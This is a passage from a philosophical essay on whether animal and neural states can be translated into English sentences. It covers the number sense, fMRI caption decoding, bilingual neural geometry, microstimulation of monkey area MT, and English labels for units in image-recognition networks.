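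Beck prefers the fourth explanation, that animals think in a non-linguistic format. His argument starts from translation. If we know only that foreign speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss", the sentence could mean almost anything. We narrow down its meaning by noticing that "Schnee" and "weiss" turn up in other sentences that the speakers accept or reject. Translating sentences therefore depends largely on translating words. Beck concludes that if the parts of an animal's thought don't correspond to words, we can't translate the whole thought precisely.

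In his comparison with the *Mona Lisa*, the description "a woman smirking slyly" is too coarse, since there are many ways to smirk slyly. A list of every coloured dot on the canvas would be detailed enough, but it would be instructions for copying the painting, which depicts a woman, not a collection of dots. Similarly, a list of the keys to press to type a newspaper's front page would not describe the news.

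Beck doesn't mean that animals think in pictures. Unlike descriptions of the *Mona Lisa*, which are too coarse, number words are too precise for a monkey's estimate. A speaker can make them less precise by adding "about" or giving a range, which is much easier than finding words for a particular smile.

### Recombining numbers

The number sense is still a natural place to look for a non-linguistic format. Most researchers think it represents numbers using an internal quantity that grows with the number of items, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. Philosophers call this an analog format. Numerals aren't analog in this way, because the numeral "8" isn't larger than the numeral "7".

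Beck's *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012) gives a reason to think such states are not built like sentences. Beck argues that analog magnitudes fail Evans's generality constraint because an animal can't recombine them as freely as a person recombines concepts. He concludes that their content is "nonconceptual".

His original example involved pigeons, but Clarke restates it for the babies in Xu and Spelke's experiment. Suppose a baby can compare two numbers only if one is at least twice the other. She can represent 8 as fewer than 16 and 12 as fewer than 24, but not 12 as fewer than 16, even though she can represent both 12 and 16. An English speaker who understands "Eight is less than sixteen" and "Twelve is less than twenty-four" can also understand "Twelve is less than sixteen".

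Clarke replies that no such cutoff exists. The formula for the observer above also implies this, because the chance of being right falls gradually towards 50 per cent as the two numbers get closer and reaches it only when they are equal. For 50 and 51 it is about 54 per cent, and for 299 and 300 it is about 50.6 per cent. An experimenter would need roughly 1,100 trials to have a good chance of detecting the first advantage over guessing, and nearly 40,000 for the second. Xu and Spelke didn't run enough trials to rule out a slight ability to tell 8 from 12.

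Emily Sanford and Justin Halberda found that adults could tell apart numbers in the ratio 50:51, given enough trials. They also compared a model in which accuracy declines smoothly with one in which people give up and guess once the ratio gets too difficult. The smooth model fitted 398 of their 410 participants significantly better. According to Clarke, Beck has since acknowledged the problem with his reading of Weber's law.

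This removes Beck's reason for saying that the number sense can't recombine "twelve" and "sixteen", but Clarke defends only a limited kind of recombination. A person who understands "twelve" can think that twelve is even, that there aren't twelve eggs left, or that there will be twelve guests next week. Nobody has shown that a baby or a monkey can use the number sense in these ways. The number sense may satisfy a version of the generality constraint that covers comparing and adding groups, but not the one that applies to English speakers.

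Clarke also thinks that these states have parts. One part picks out a group and another represents how many items it has, so the whole means something like "That group is about six in number". In an experiment by Darko Odic and Halberda, people moved their eyes differently when comparing the total areas of two groups than when comparing their numbers. Clarke takes this as evidence that people first pick out a group and then measure one of its properties. If he is right, the parts of an analog state can match English phrases quite well, and Beck's argument from format doesn't apply to one of its best candidates. The main gap in Clarke's case is that nearly all the evidence he describes comes from people, even though other animals have a number sense too.

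### Crelier's reply, and what format changes

Crelier grants that non-conceptual thoughts would be hard to put into words, but argues that some animals have conceptual thoughts as well. His main example is the scrub jay, which hides worms and nuts and comes back for them later. In a study by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998), jays learned that worms go bad over time and preferred places where they had hidden worms recently. Crelier infers that a jay can think of the same worm as fresh or rotten, and can think of different insects as rotten. It could then have a thought that we could express as "The worms are rotten".

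Crelier lists four signs of conceptual thought, and the number sense shows at least two of them. One is the ability to apply different properties to one thing and one property to different things. People can judge the same dots by area or by number, and Barth's children could compare the number of dots with the number of tones. Another is the ability to think about something without a stimulus present, which the children did when they remembered the hidden dots. The other two are sensitivity to mistakes and a network of connected thoughts, and the experiments on number provide much less evidence of these. By Crelier's criteria, the number sense may therefore be partly conceptual and partly non-conceptual.

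Crelier doesn't claim an exact match even for the jay. He distinguishes direct attributions, in which we claim the animal has the same concepts as we do, from indirect ones, in which we use our own concepts to pick out the content of its thought. "The dog believes that the head of the bank has arrived" is indirect, since it can be true of a dog that knows nothing about banks. He concedes that direct attributions will rarely succeed with animals. He defends something closer to what Dennett calls describing a thought than to expressing it.

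Experiments can still narrow the description down, as one of his examples shows. Rats in a cross-shaped maze might remember where food is as the end of a series of movements, as a position relative to their own bodies, as a place in the maze, or as a place in the surrounding room. If a rat starts from a different arm and still finds the food, it isn't just repeating its movements. Bermúdez argues that tests like this favour "The food is at coordinates (x, y) in the maze". Beck objects that we can't simply attribute this sentence to a rat, which presumably has no concept of a coordinate. His objection is fair, but the tests still show that the rat's thought concerns a place in the maze, whether or not the rat thinks of that place in coordinates.

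Two representations can differ in format without differing in content. A clock with hands and a digital clock can both show a quarter past three, and Clarke and Beck point out that a continuous vehicle can represent separate whole numbers. However, they think a difference in format brings a difference in mode of presentation, because the brain has to do some work to convert one format into another. But converting "100" in binary into "4" also takes work, and someone who does it slowly may still mean the same number by both. The amount of work is therefore a poor measure of how much two contents differ.

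Format matters more when it limits what the rest of the brain can do with a state. If estimates of 80 scatter as widely as in the table, a monkey will almost never treat 80 dots and 81 dots differently, and it gains very little when it does. On Heemskerk's view that a signal represents only what the rest of the brain can use, this counts against "eighty" as a translation. But this is because of the noise, not the analog format, since a less noisy analog system could separate 80 from 81, and a digital one with enough errors could not. "About eighty" could still be correct on the same occasions as the monkey's state, if we state how wide a margin "about" allows.

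## What decoding brain activity into sentences shows

When a researcher describes a monkey's estimate as "about eight", the researcher chooses those words. A brain decoder seems to remove that choice, because a program takes in a recording of brain activity and produces a sentence. If the program's sentences are right often enough, readers may conclude that the brain activity had the same meaning as the sentence.

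Most earlier decoders that produced text predicted words from the brain activity of people who were listening to stories or producing speech. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) still use one from 2023 for comparison in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*. When someone listens to an English story, the stimulus already contains the English words. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, used silent videos instead, which makes his decoder a better test of whether English fits a brain state that English didn't evoke.

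### From blood flow to a sentence

Six native speakers of Japanese spent about 17 hours each on Horikawa's experiments. They watched 2,180 video clips, most a few seconds long, inside an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow as a rough guide to neural activity. The scanner divided the brain into 2 mm cubes called voxels and recorded a level of activity for each.

Online workers wrote 20 English captions for each clip. Horikawa used a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to turn each caption into a long list of numbers called features. Captions with similar meanings get similar lists. He averaged each clip's 20 lists into one.

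The next step was to fit a map from voxels to features. For each feature the map is just a weighted sum:

predicted feature = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activity levels of the voxels, w₁ to wₙ are weights, and c is a constant. A computer finds the weights that bring the predictions close to the real features of the training clips, with a penalty for large weights to keep the map from fitting only those clips. Horikawa kept 72 clips out of the training. When a participant watched one of these, the map turned the activity into a list of predicted features.

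To turn the predicted features into a sentence, the program searches for one whose features match them as closely as possible. It starts from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model, trained to fill in blanks, creates new candidates by adding or replacing words. The first model computes each candidate's features, and the program keeps the closest matches. After 100 rounds, the result is usually a description of the clip.

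Horikawa used a simple weighted sum because a more flexible program can build a sentence from a list of objects. Given "dog", "ball" and "grass", it might write "A dog chases a ball across the grass" even if nothing in the brain activity indicated chasing.

### What the scores measure

Horikawa compared each description with the captions of the correct video and of 99 others. The correct video was the best match about half the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. In a second experiment, participants closed their eyes and recalled one of the 72 test videos. For the participant with the highest score, the correct video was the best match nearly 40 per cent of the time, again out of 100 candidates, using a map fitted only to activity from watching.

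Those are high scores, but picking out a video is easier than describing it correctly. If the other 99 clips all took place on dry land, "A dog is swimming" would pick out a clip of a duck on a pond. Horikawa notes that some descriptions got the objects wrong but still conveyed that several things were interacting.

He also tested whether the descriptions were more than lists of words. "A bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same words, and only the order shows which animal eats the other. When he shuffled the words, or only the nouns, the descriptions distinguished the correct video from the others less well, though still fairly well. The original order also matched the features predicted from brain activity better than almost any shuffled version did. This second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the search had chosen that order for matching those same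 features, while the first test compared the descriptions with captions that other people wrote.

The clips came from the web, which has more videos of dogs biting men than of men biting dogs. Horikawa accepts that the decoder may be relying on what usually happens in such scenes, and that only videos of unusual events could settle whether it is.

### Where the words come from

In one analysis, Horikawa refitted the map using captions whose words he had shuffled. The program then produced incoherent strings of words from the same recordings, though many of the words still suited the video. So the brain activity alone didn't determine whether the output was a sentence.

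The captions also limited what the decoder could describe. Horikawa had asked the workers to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions, and the decoder's descriptions rarely mentioned emotions. If a snake frightened a participant, the program had not been trained to describe the fear. Japanese captions and a Japanese language model would presumably have turned the same activity into Japanese sentences, and it would be hard to argue that the activity contained the English sentence rather than the Japanese one, or the reverse.

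The result is still legitimate, since human translators also bring their own English. But a fluent sentence is no evidence about the brain, because the program would produce some kind of English even from a recording of noise. Guo and colleagues therefore compared their decoder with one that writes text without brain data. Their decoder did better in Chinese, English and French, and only the size of that advantage is evidence about the listeners. Horikawa calls his own method "an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content", which is close to Egan's idea of a gloss.

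A correct caption may also describe the video rather than the viewer's state. Suppose a participant mistook a blowing newspaper in one of the clips for a cat. "A newspaper blows down a street" would have counted as a success and "A cat runs down a street" as a failure, although the second sentence is much closer to what the participant experienced. The same ambiguity arises when researchers predict brain activity from sentences. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, they use a sentence such as "Some children playing" in place of a picture and predict the brain activity that a picture with that caption would produce.

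The recall experiment partly answers this worry, because the participants had their eyes closed and the description had to come from something in their heads. They had just read a verbal cue, but descriptions generated from brain activity during the cue were close to chance for most of them. But Horikawa scored the results against captions of the video he had asked them to recall, so if a participant misremembered a clip, an accurate decoder would have scored worse.

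One of Horikawa's results concerns the viewers more directly. After some of the clips, participants rated how well various captions fitted what they had seen, and the decoder's descriptions were closer to the captions they rated highly. But a caption might get a high rating because it describes the video well. The result would be more convincing if two people saw the same clip differently, one as a cat and one as a newspaper, and the decoder's output matched what each of them saw.

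### One speaker, two languages

Researchers can also study meaning in the brain by keeping the meaning the same and changing the words. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, published in *Cell* the same year. The participants were four people with severe epilepsy who had spoken both English and Spanish since age four or five. Doctors had placed fine electrodes in their brains to find where their seizures began. The researchers used these electrodes to record hundreds of single neurons in the hippocampus while the participants listened to stories, read short phrases aloud and held conversations in both languages.

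Only a few in every hundred neurons fired a lot for both an English word and its Spanish translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Most neurons responded strongly to one set of English words and a largely unrelated set of Spanish words.

For each word, the researchers treated the activity of all the neurons as one point in a space with a dimension for every neuron, then measured the distances between the points. Words that were far apart in English tended to have translations that were far apart in Spanish, even though the individual neurons responded differently in the two languages.

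Two neurons and three words are enough to show how this can happen. The numbers below are invented firing rates.

| English word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Spanish word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 5 | perro | 5 | 5 |
| cat | 8 | 5 | gato | 5 | 8 |
| door | 5 | 9 | puerta | 1 | 5 |

The distance between two words is

√[(difference in neuron 1)² + (difference in neuron 2)²]

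"Dog" and "cat" are 3 apart, "dog" and "door" are 4 apart, and "cat" and "door" are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. The Spanish distances are also 3, 4 and 5, so the words form the same triangle in both languages, but the Spanish triangle is rotated 90 degrees. Neuron 1 separates "cat" from "dog" but not "gato" from "perro", which neuron 2 separates instead. Any mechanism that distinguishes the two animals must therefore read the neurons differently in each language. According to the study's preprint, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, this difference may help keep the languages from interfering with each other.

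Four people and two related languages are a small sample, but fMRI studies have found something similar on a coarser scale. Guo and colleagues compared separate groups of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French listeners, who heard the same narrative in their own languages. Events that produced very different activity in one group tended to do so in the others. A decoder fitted to one language also worked better than chance on another. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) fitted models to the brain activity of people who heard a story in one language, and those models predicted the activity of people who heard it in another.

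Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) describes an experiment in which English–Chinese bilinguals read stories in both languages. Their brains organised meaning in mostly the same way for both, but each language systematically altered how the same meaning was represented. If having the same meaning required identical brain patterns, hardly any word would have an exact translation, even for one person who speaks both languages perfectly.

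### Matching distances, different topics

These experiments show that speakers can regard the meaning as the same even when the vehicles differ greatly. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory that would justify the further claim that the distances make the meaning the same. *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) illustrates his idea with a space of possible patterns of activity, in which a concept is a region and the middle of the region is the prototype, or most typical case.

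In 1992 Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that two brains have different neurons, so nobody can compare positions in their spaces without first deciding which dimensions mean the same thing. But the theory was supposed to explain sameness of content in the first place. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way around this problem for artificial neural networks. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distances between the responses within each network, and compared the two sets of distances. This method doesn't require matching the networks' dimensions, and the networks can even have different numbers of units. Townsend (2023) later extended it to test several theories of this kind, including Churchland's. The method would work equally well for the invented neurons above, since we never had to decide whether neuron 1 has the same function in both languages.

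However, the method requires the items to be matched first. The researchers knew that "perro" goes with "dog" before they compared any distances. Suppose two cells in a rat respond to the smells of banana, cheese and smoke with exactly the firing rates in the English half of the table. The distances are again 3, 4 and 5. If we pair banana with "dog", cheese with "cat" and smoke with "door", the distances agree perfectly, but the rat's response to banana doesn't mean "dog".

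More items would make a coincidence less likely, but they wouldn't remove the difficulty. The distances between any number of items don't determine what the items are about, just as an unlabelled plan could show a village or the wiring of a radio. Sometimes the distances don't even determine which item is which. If three items are all the same distance apart, they can be paired with another such set in six equally good ways.

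Distances can also agree because of the stimuli an experimenter chooses. If one mechanism responds only to size and another only to brightness, they will produce matching distances for a set of pictures in which larger objects are always proportionally brighter. Adding a large dark object would end the match. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that roughly this kind of mistake, inferring similar mechanisms from similar distances, could explain some of the contradictory results in comparisons between primate vision and artificial networks.

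It is also unclear how close a match has to be. Guo and colleagues use a correlation that depends only on how the distances rank by size. By that measure, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 6 perfectly matches one with sides 3, 4 and 5, though other measures would distinguish them. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the literature for being full of competing measures.

A supporter of Churchland could add causes to the theory. The rat's cell responds to bananas and the bilingual's neurons respond to talk of dogs, so causes could determine what each set of points is about, and distances could determine how the brain arranges it. This combination is sensible and handles the banana case, but we would still need to know which cause counts, which is what Neander and Millikan disagreed about in the case of the frog. The combination would also need something more to explain when a signal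 is false, because a complete table of distances between "dog", "cat" and "door" doesn't include a claim about any dog.

Yan's team found a matching arrangement in mBERT, a language model trained on text in many languages. According to Yan, how words look affects mBERT's arrangement more than the brain's. If a shared arrangement were enough for shared content, activity in these models would mean roughly what activity in the patients' neurons means. It is at least as plausible that the models and the brain both picked up patterns in how people use words.

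### When similar isn't close enough

Because neural recordings are noisy, two sets of distances will never match exactly, so in practice a theory based on distances can show only that two contents are similar. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue that similar contents can't replace identical ones, and they include Stich among the philosophers who disagree.

Their simplest example is the sentence "Nixon is dead". A theory of meaning should imply that this sentence is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a condition much like death, but he is alive. If "is dead" stood for a range of similar conditions, the theory would wrongly count him as dead. The same applies to a neural signal. A clearing with a tiger in it looks much like the same clearing without one, and an animal that treats them as the same is likely to be killed.

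Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity causes trouble when we combine words. If "dog" contributes the same meaning to "brown dog" and "green dog", we can work out what the phrases mean from their parts. Similarity doesn't carry over in this way. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but it doesn't follow that cats are like explosions. A translation scheme for a whole language has to build endlessly many sentences from a finite list of words, so it depends on each word keeping the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore conclude that similarity can't support translation either.

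This last argument is strong against anyone who wants to explain English by similarity alone. It matters less for a toad's prey signal, which has almost no parts to combine. Fodor and Lepore also say that any two things are similar in some respect, and that it can matter which. A scientist can agree and state the respect, for example by claiming that two patterns preserve the order of distances among 500 nouns, but that is a different claim from saying that the patterns mean the same thing.

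### Information that the brain may not use

A decoder uses any information in the recording that helps it identify the sentence, whether or not the brain uses that information. Similarly, a detective can learn from a postmark where someone posted a letter, and a smudge may show that the writer was left-handed, but neither is part of the letter's message to its reader.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that distances between patterns of brain activity, measured in the right way, capture all the information that would be available to any mechanism that adds up the neurons' activity with suitable weights. Horikawa's map is such a mechanism, but it runs on a computer and doesn't show whether any part of the brain adds up activity in the same way. This matters because, in Heemskerk's terms, only what the rest of the brain can use is a candidate for content.

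The gap between what is measured and what neurons signal is wider with fMRI. The activity level of a voxel, here a 2 mm cube, reflects changes in blood flow around a great many cells. No neuron receives that level as input, so the numbers in Horikawa's formula can't be the signals that one part of the brain sends to another. They are evidence about those signals, which may be much more detailed or organised differently.

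Maps of which regions "contribute" to decoding need similar care. Guo and colleagues removed the data from one small region at a time and measured how much worse their decoder became. Its performance fell most for regions in the left and right temporal lobes. This shows where the decoder found its information, but not which regions the listeners needed to follow the story, because their brains were intact throughout.

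Mistakes could help show whether a decoder draws on information that the participant also uses. If a participant later described a dog in a clip as a fox, and the decoder had also produced "fox", the decoder would probably be drawing on something the participant used too. A more direct test is to alter the brain activity and see whether the person's behaviour changes accordingly.

### From speakers to animals

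Horikawa suggests that his method could be used on infants and animals. His reason is that the program could turn the participants' brain activity into English even though they were native speakers of Japanese watching silent videos. One of the six had only limited English.

He supports this with an analysis that leaves out the language areas. He located them in each participant by comparing brain responses to Japanese sentences and strings of invented words, and to clear and degraded speech. A decoder fitted without these areas still picked the correct video out of 100 nearly half the time, and shuffling the words still made its descriptions worse. Using the language areas alone gave poor results. So a good deal of information about who is doing what to whom is available elsewhere in the brain.

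But the language areas left out of the analysis were still working normally while the participants watched, and could affect the rest of the brain. The participants also knew that they would have to rate written descriptions after some clips, which gave them a reason to put what they saw into words. Even if none of them did, they had spent decades learning to divide up the world as speakers do. Horikawa mentions evidence that people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language, can still understand complicated visual events. That is better evidence than the decoding analysis that such understanding doesn't need working language areas, although most people with aphasia learned to speak long before they lost the ability.

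A similar caution applies to the bilingual study. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* quotes Sameer Sheth, one of the study's senior authors, as saying that the brain may store meaning "in a language-independent format". The results support this if "language-independent" means belonging to neither English nor Spanish. They don't show that a creature with no language would have the same format, because all four participants were fluent speakers and all three tasks used words. The researchers don't know whether people are born with the shared arrangement or acquire it with a second language, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*.

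Scientists can work out a rat's position from its place cells, and the measurements of a face from a macaque's face cells. The results are coordinates and measurements, which a person then has to put into English. Researchers can also measure how much neural responses to different stimuli differ, and compare the pattern of differences across species. A page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit on this method lists a 2009 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte on relating the activity of neural populations in humans, monkeys and computer models. If a monkey's and a person's responses to the same photographs showed the same pattern, that would be good evidence that they notice similar differences between the photographs. But the monkey's response to one group of photographs could mean "face", or it could mean something else that happens to sort these photographs in the same way.

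Suppose someone scanned a dog's brain while it watched video clips, then trained a decoder like Horikawa's on the scans and on captions written by human volunteers. One clip shows a man opening an umbrella. If the dog's brain responds distinctively to umbrellas, the program may well produce "A man opens an umbrella", even though the dog might have noticed only that something large and black suddenly appeared. If the volunteers had written "A big dark thing springs out", the program would have learned to produce that sentence from the same brain activity.

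The experiment could still be useful if its designers looked at which clips the decoder failed to tell apart. They could include clips of cats climbing oaks, climbing maples and hiding behind walls. If the decoder could tell the trees from the walls but never an oak from a maple, however much data it had, that would be some reason to prefer "tree" to "oak" in a report of what the dog saw. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the dog's neurons might distinguish the two trees in a way too fine for the scanner to pick up.

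## Changing a signal to test an English description

Suppose a neuroscientist thinks that a cell in a toad's brain means "There's a worm there". Besides recording the cell and decoding its activity, she can interfere with the signal and check whether the results are what she would expect if the cell had that meaning. She can do this with four kinds of test.

1. She can present cases where her sentence is true and a rival is false, or the reverse, as Ewert did with his cardboard worms. If the cell fires when her sentence is false, either she has the wrong sentence or the cell has made a mistake.
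2. She can make the cell fire, or stop it from firing, and see whether the toad behaves as the sentence predicts. If it doesn't, the cell may carry information about worms that the toad never uses.
3. She can change what the consumer needs, for example by giving the toad a new task. "There's a worm there" is as useful for avoiding worms as for catching them. If the signal can lead only to catching, "Catch that" may be a better translation.
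4. She can check whether the signal combines with others as English words do. If it doesn't, the sentence has structure that the signal lacks, though the two might still be correct on the same occasions.

Nobody has put a toad's cell through all four, but experiments on monkeys that judge moving dots come fairly close.

### Adding a current to moving dots

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome reported using an electric current to activate motion-sensitive neurons in rhesus monkeys. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment and some related work. The neurons were in area MT, a part of the visual cortex where more than 90 per cent of cells respond best to movement in a particular direction. Cells that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a weak current can activate a group of cells that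 mostly share a preference.

The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while dots appeared in a circle to one side. Some of the dots moved together, either in the direction that the neurons near the electrode preferred or in the opposite direction, and the rest jumped about at random. When the dots vanished, two lights came on. The monkey looked at one of them to report which way the dots had moved, and got a drink if it was right. On a random half of the trials, the electrode delivered a current of 10 microamps while the dots were visible.

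The experimenters tried this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkey's judgements at 30 sites, and at 29 of those it made the monkey report the neurons' preferred direction more often. At one site, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7 per cent of the dots move in that direction, and at another the figure was 20.1 per cent. If the neurons at the second site preferred upward motion, a monkey watching completely random dots with the current on would answer "up" about as often as it normally would with a fifth of the dots moving up.

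Recordings had already shown that single MT neurons often distinguished the two directions about as well as the monkey did. Damage to MT also made a monkey need three to eight times as many coordinated dots, but didn't affect how well it judged the tilt of stationary stripes. The current's effect depended on which neurons it reached, so MT is unlikely to have only given some other area a general boost. In one case, applying the current at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart pushed the monkey's judgements in opposite directions.

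The results also count against translating the signal as a command such as "Look up". The positions of the lights varied from site to site and weren't systematically connected with any direction of motion. The current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the scene that the stimulated neurons didn't cover, whereas a command to move the eyes should work wherever the dots are. "Upward motion here" is therefore a better translation than either "Look up" or "upward motion" with no location.

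The results also fit other English descriptions of the signal. The monkey's eyes were still, so whatever moved on the screen also moved across its retina, and the signal could be about the retinal image just as well as the dots. The monkey could also give only two answers, so "more upward than downward" and "up is the better answer" fit as well as "upward".

We also don't know what the monkey saw. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, point out that people often see spots of light when doctors stimulate their visual cortex. A monkey might have noticed a flash and changed its answer for that reason. A later MT experiment provides evidence against this, because a monkey leaned towards the non-preferred answer even on trials without the current. If it could have told the trials apart, it would have earned more drinks by leaning that way only when the current was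 on, which would have nearly cancelled the current's effect.

### "Rightward" and "rightward and near"

Many MT neurons also respond best to things at a particular depth, which the brain can work out from small differences between the two eyes' images. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013) used a display for which "rightward" and "rightward and near" lead to different predictions. Two transparent sheets of dots, one moving left and the other right, together looked like a rotating cylinder. The cylinder turned counterclockwise if the nearer sheet moved right and clockwise if the farther sheet did.

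The display always contained rightward and leftward motion, so a signal that meant only "rightward" shouldn't have favoured either answer. But stimulating a site that preferred near, rightward motion made a monkey answer "counterclockwise" more often, while stimulating one that preferred far, rightward motion made the same monkey answer "clockwise" more often. Stimulation significantly changed judgements at 31 of 48 sites in two monkeys, mostly in the direction that the neurons' preferences predicted.

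A researcher who had used only the earlier display could have called both sites "rightward" without finding a counterexample. The result doesn't cover all of MT, because Krug and colleagues chose sites with a preference for depth. "Rightward" alone may be the best description of other sites.

### Giving the monkey a different question

DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, stimulated 102 sites while three monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, a task in which depth was irrelevant. In two of the monkeys, stimulation had large effects on these judgments at sites with little preference for depth and hardly any at sites with a strong preference, even when the dots were at the preferred depth. In a separate set of 571 recordings, neurons with a strong preference for depth distinguished directions just as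 well as the others, so the difference wasn't due to poorer information about direction.

One of these two monkeys later learned to judge depth. Stimulating sites with a strong depth preference then affected its judgements, while stimulating other sites had little or no effect. At least in these two tasks, the monkey used many of the depth-preferring sites as if their activity meant only "far", even though "upward and far" would have been a reasonable description of them from recordings alone.

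The third monkey used both kinds of site to judge direction. It also did better, needing about 16 per cent of the dots to move together, compared with about 22 per cent for the others. So neurons with similar preferences can have different effects in different animals, perhaps because the animals use different strategies. But Heemskerk's limit concerns what the rest of the brain *can* use, and an animal that ignores a signal in one task might still use it in another. Krug's monkeys used direction and depth together when their task required it.

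Changing the task can also reveal a second reading of a signal. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in MST, another area that responds to motion. Stimulating the site with a current made a monkey answer "clockwise" more often when it was judging rotation, and "rightward" more often when it was judging movement from side to side. Neither word alone fully describes what the site signals. Bergman could say that the signal has both contents, but the current activates many cells at once, so the two contents might belong to different cells.

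In other cases, a new task narrows the description. Cicmil and Krug report that when Uka and DeAngelis stimulated MT, the stimulation changed monkeys' judgements of whether dots were nearer or farther than the point where the monkey was looking. It didn't change fine judgements of whether a patch was nearer or farther than its immediate surroundings, although some of the neurons were sensitive enough to help. "Farther than where I'm looking" is therefore a better translation than "farther than what's around it". A recording that showed only a preference for far things would support either translation.

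### Up and to the right

In most of these experiments the monkey chose between two answers, which makes it hard to see how signals combine. Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025), in *Linking neural population formatting to function*, let two monkeys report any direction by looking at a point on a ring. The size of the reward depended on both the accuracy of the answer and the part of the ring the monkey chose, so the monkey had to take both into account.

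When the experimenters stimulated MT, the monkeys' answers fell between the direction of the dots and the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. If the dots moved right and the neurons preferred up, the monkey would report a diagonal direction, similar to "up and to the right" in English. But the answers shifted further towards the neurons' preferred direction when fewer of the dots moved together, and the English phrase doesn't specify how much each direction counts. The similarity also fails for opposites. "Up and down" describes something that goes one way and then the other, whereas the monkeys occasionally reported just one of the two directions when these were nearly opposite and the reward no longer depended on where they looked.

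Stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex, which helps with decisions, had a different effect. The monkeys sometimes reported the direction of the dots and sometimes the stimulated site's preferred direction, but never a direction in between. The current also had a much stronger effect when the preferred direction matched a part of the ring that earned a large reward. "Up is the answer to give" might therefore describe such a site better than "upward motion". A decoder can get both the direction and the reward from either area, so decoding alone wouldn't have given a reason to describe the two areas differently.

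Averaging two directions still falls far short of the recombination that Evans's generality constraint requires. None of these experiments tested whether a monkey could use the signal to represent that the dots were *not* moving up, or that they would move up later.

### English labels for units in a network

Artificial networks that recognise images are much easier to test. An experimenter can show a network any picture and switch off a single unit (a small part of the network that produces a number for each part of a picture) without disturbing its neighbours. Many of these networks have learned from photographs and not from text, although English still influences them indirectly if people chose the categories for sorting the photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential attempt to give units English labels, therefore also included networks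 that had learned in other ways, such as by colouring photographs or solving puzzles.

They started with photographs in which people had marked the areas that showed a dog, a wheel, a striped texture and so on. They then found the areas where each unit responded most strongly, keeping only the top 0.5 per cent of its responses, and compared these with the marked areas for every label:

overlap score = cases where both the unit and the label apply / cases where either applies

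Suppose a unit responds strongly to 100 patches and people have labelled 80 patches "dog". If 60 patches are in both groups, 120 are in at least one, and the score is 60/120, or 0.5. A perfect match would score 1. The unit gets whichever label scores highest.

Bau and colleagues accepted a label if its score was above 0.04, which is very low. If people had labelled 160 patches "dog" and only 11 of the unit's 100 patches were among them, the two sets would share 11 of 249 patches. The score would be about 0.044, and the unit would count as a dog detector. The exact cut-off made little difference when comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it matters a lot for working out what a unit means. In one network, the method gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had called "horizontal lines". Photographs of window blinds, which have horizontal lines but no crosswalk, would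 help to decide between the two labels.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even with this generous cut-off, only a small fraction of units qualified in the network that did best, and only about a quarter of the labels matched any unit. The paper also argues that overlap doesn't show how removing a unit would affect the network.

Newer studies test labels against all of a unit's responses, not just the strongest. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid online workers to mark which photographs contained the thing a label named. They then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the unit's responses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For 1,000 pairs of unit and label, from two networks and five labelling methods, the average correlation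 ranged from 0.12 for the worst method to 0.19 for the best. A correlation of 0.19 means the label accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the unit's responses.

The workers' mistakes probably lowered the scores. Also, a label that either applies or doesn't can't fully match a response that varies by degrees. Descriptions such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat" did somewhat better in an automated comparison. In one network, allowing more than one concept raised the best correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. But a weighted sum like this is hardly an English expression, and it's unclear what would make it true.

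Other methods score much higher on some measures. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) have a language model suggest a label for a unit. They then generate pictures of what the label describes, measure the unit's response and use the result to suggest a better label. In one case this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". Depending on the network, a unit responded more strongly to a generated picture of its final label than to a comparison picture 93 to 97 per cent of the time. But the correlation between label and response over a range of images was only about 0.03 to 0.08.

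These results are compatible. If a unit responds strongly to strawberries, fire engines and red umbrellas, it will respond more to pictures of strawberries than to most other pictures, but the label "strawberry" will leave out most of what it responds to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also tests labels with generated pictures. It gives the top score of 1 to the label on a list whose pictures excite the unit most, so a label can score 1 just because all the others are worse.

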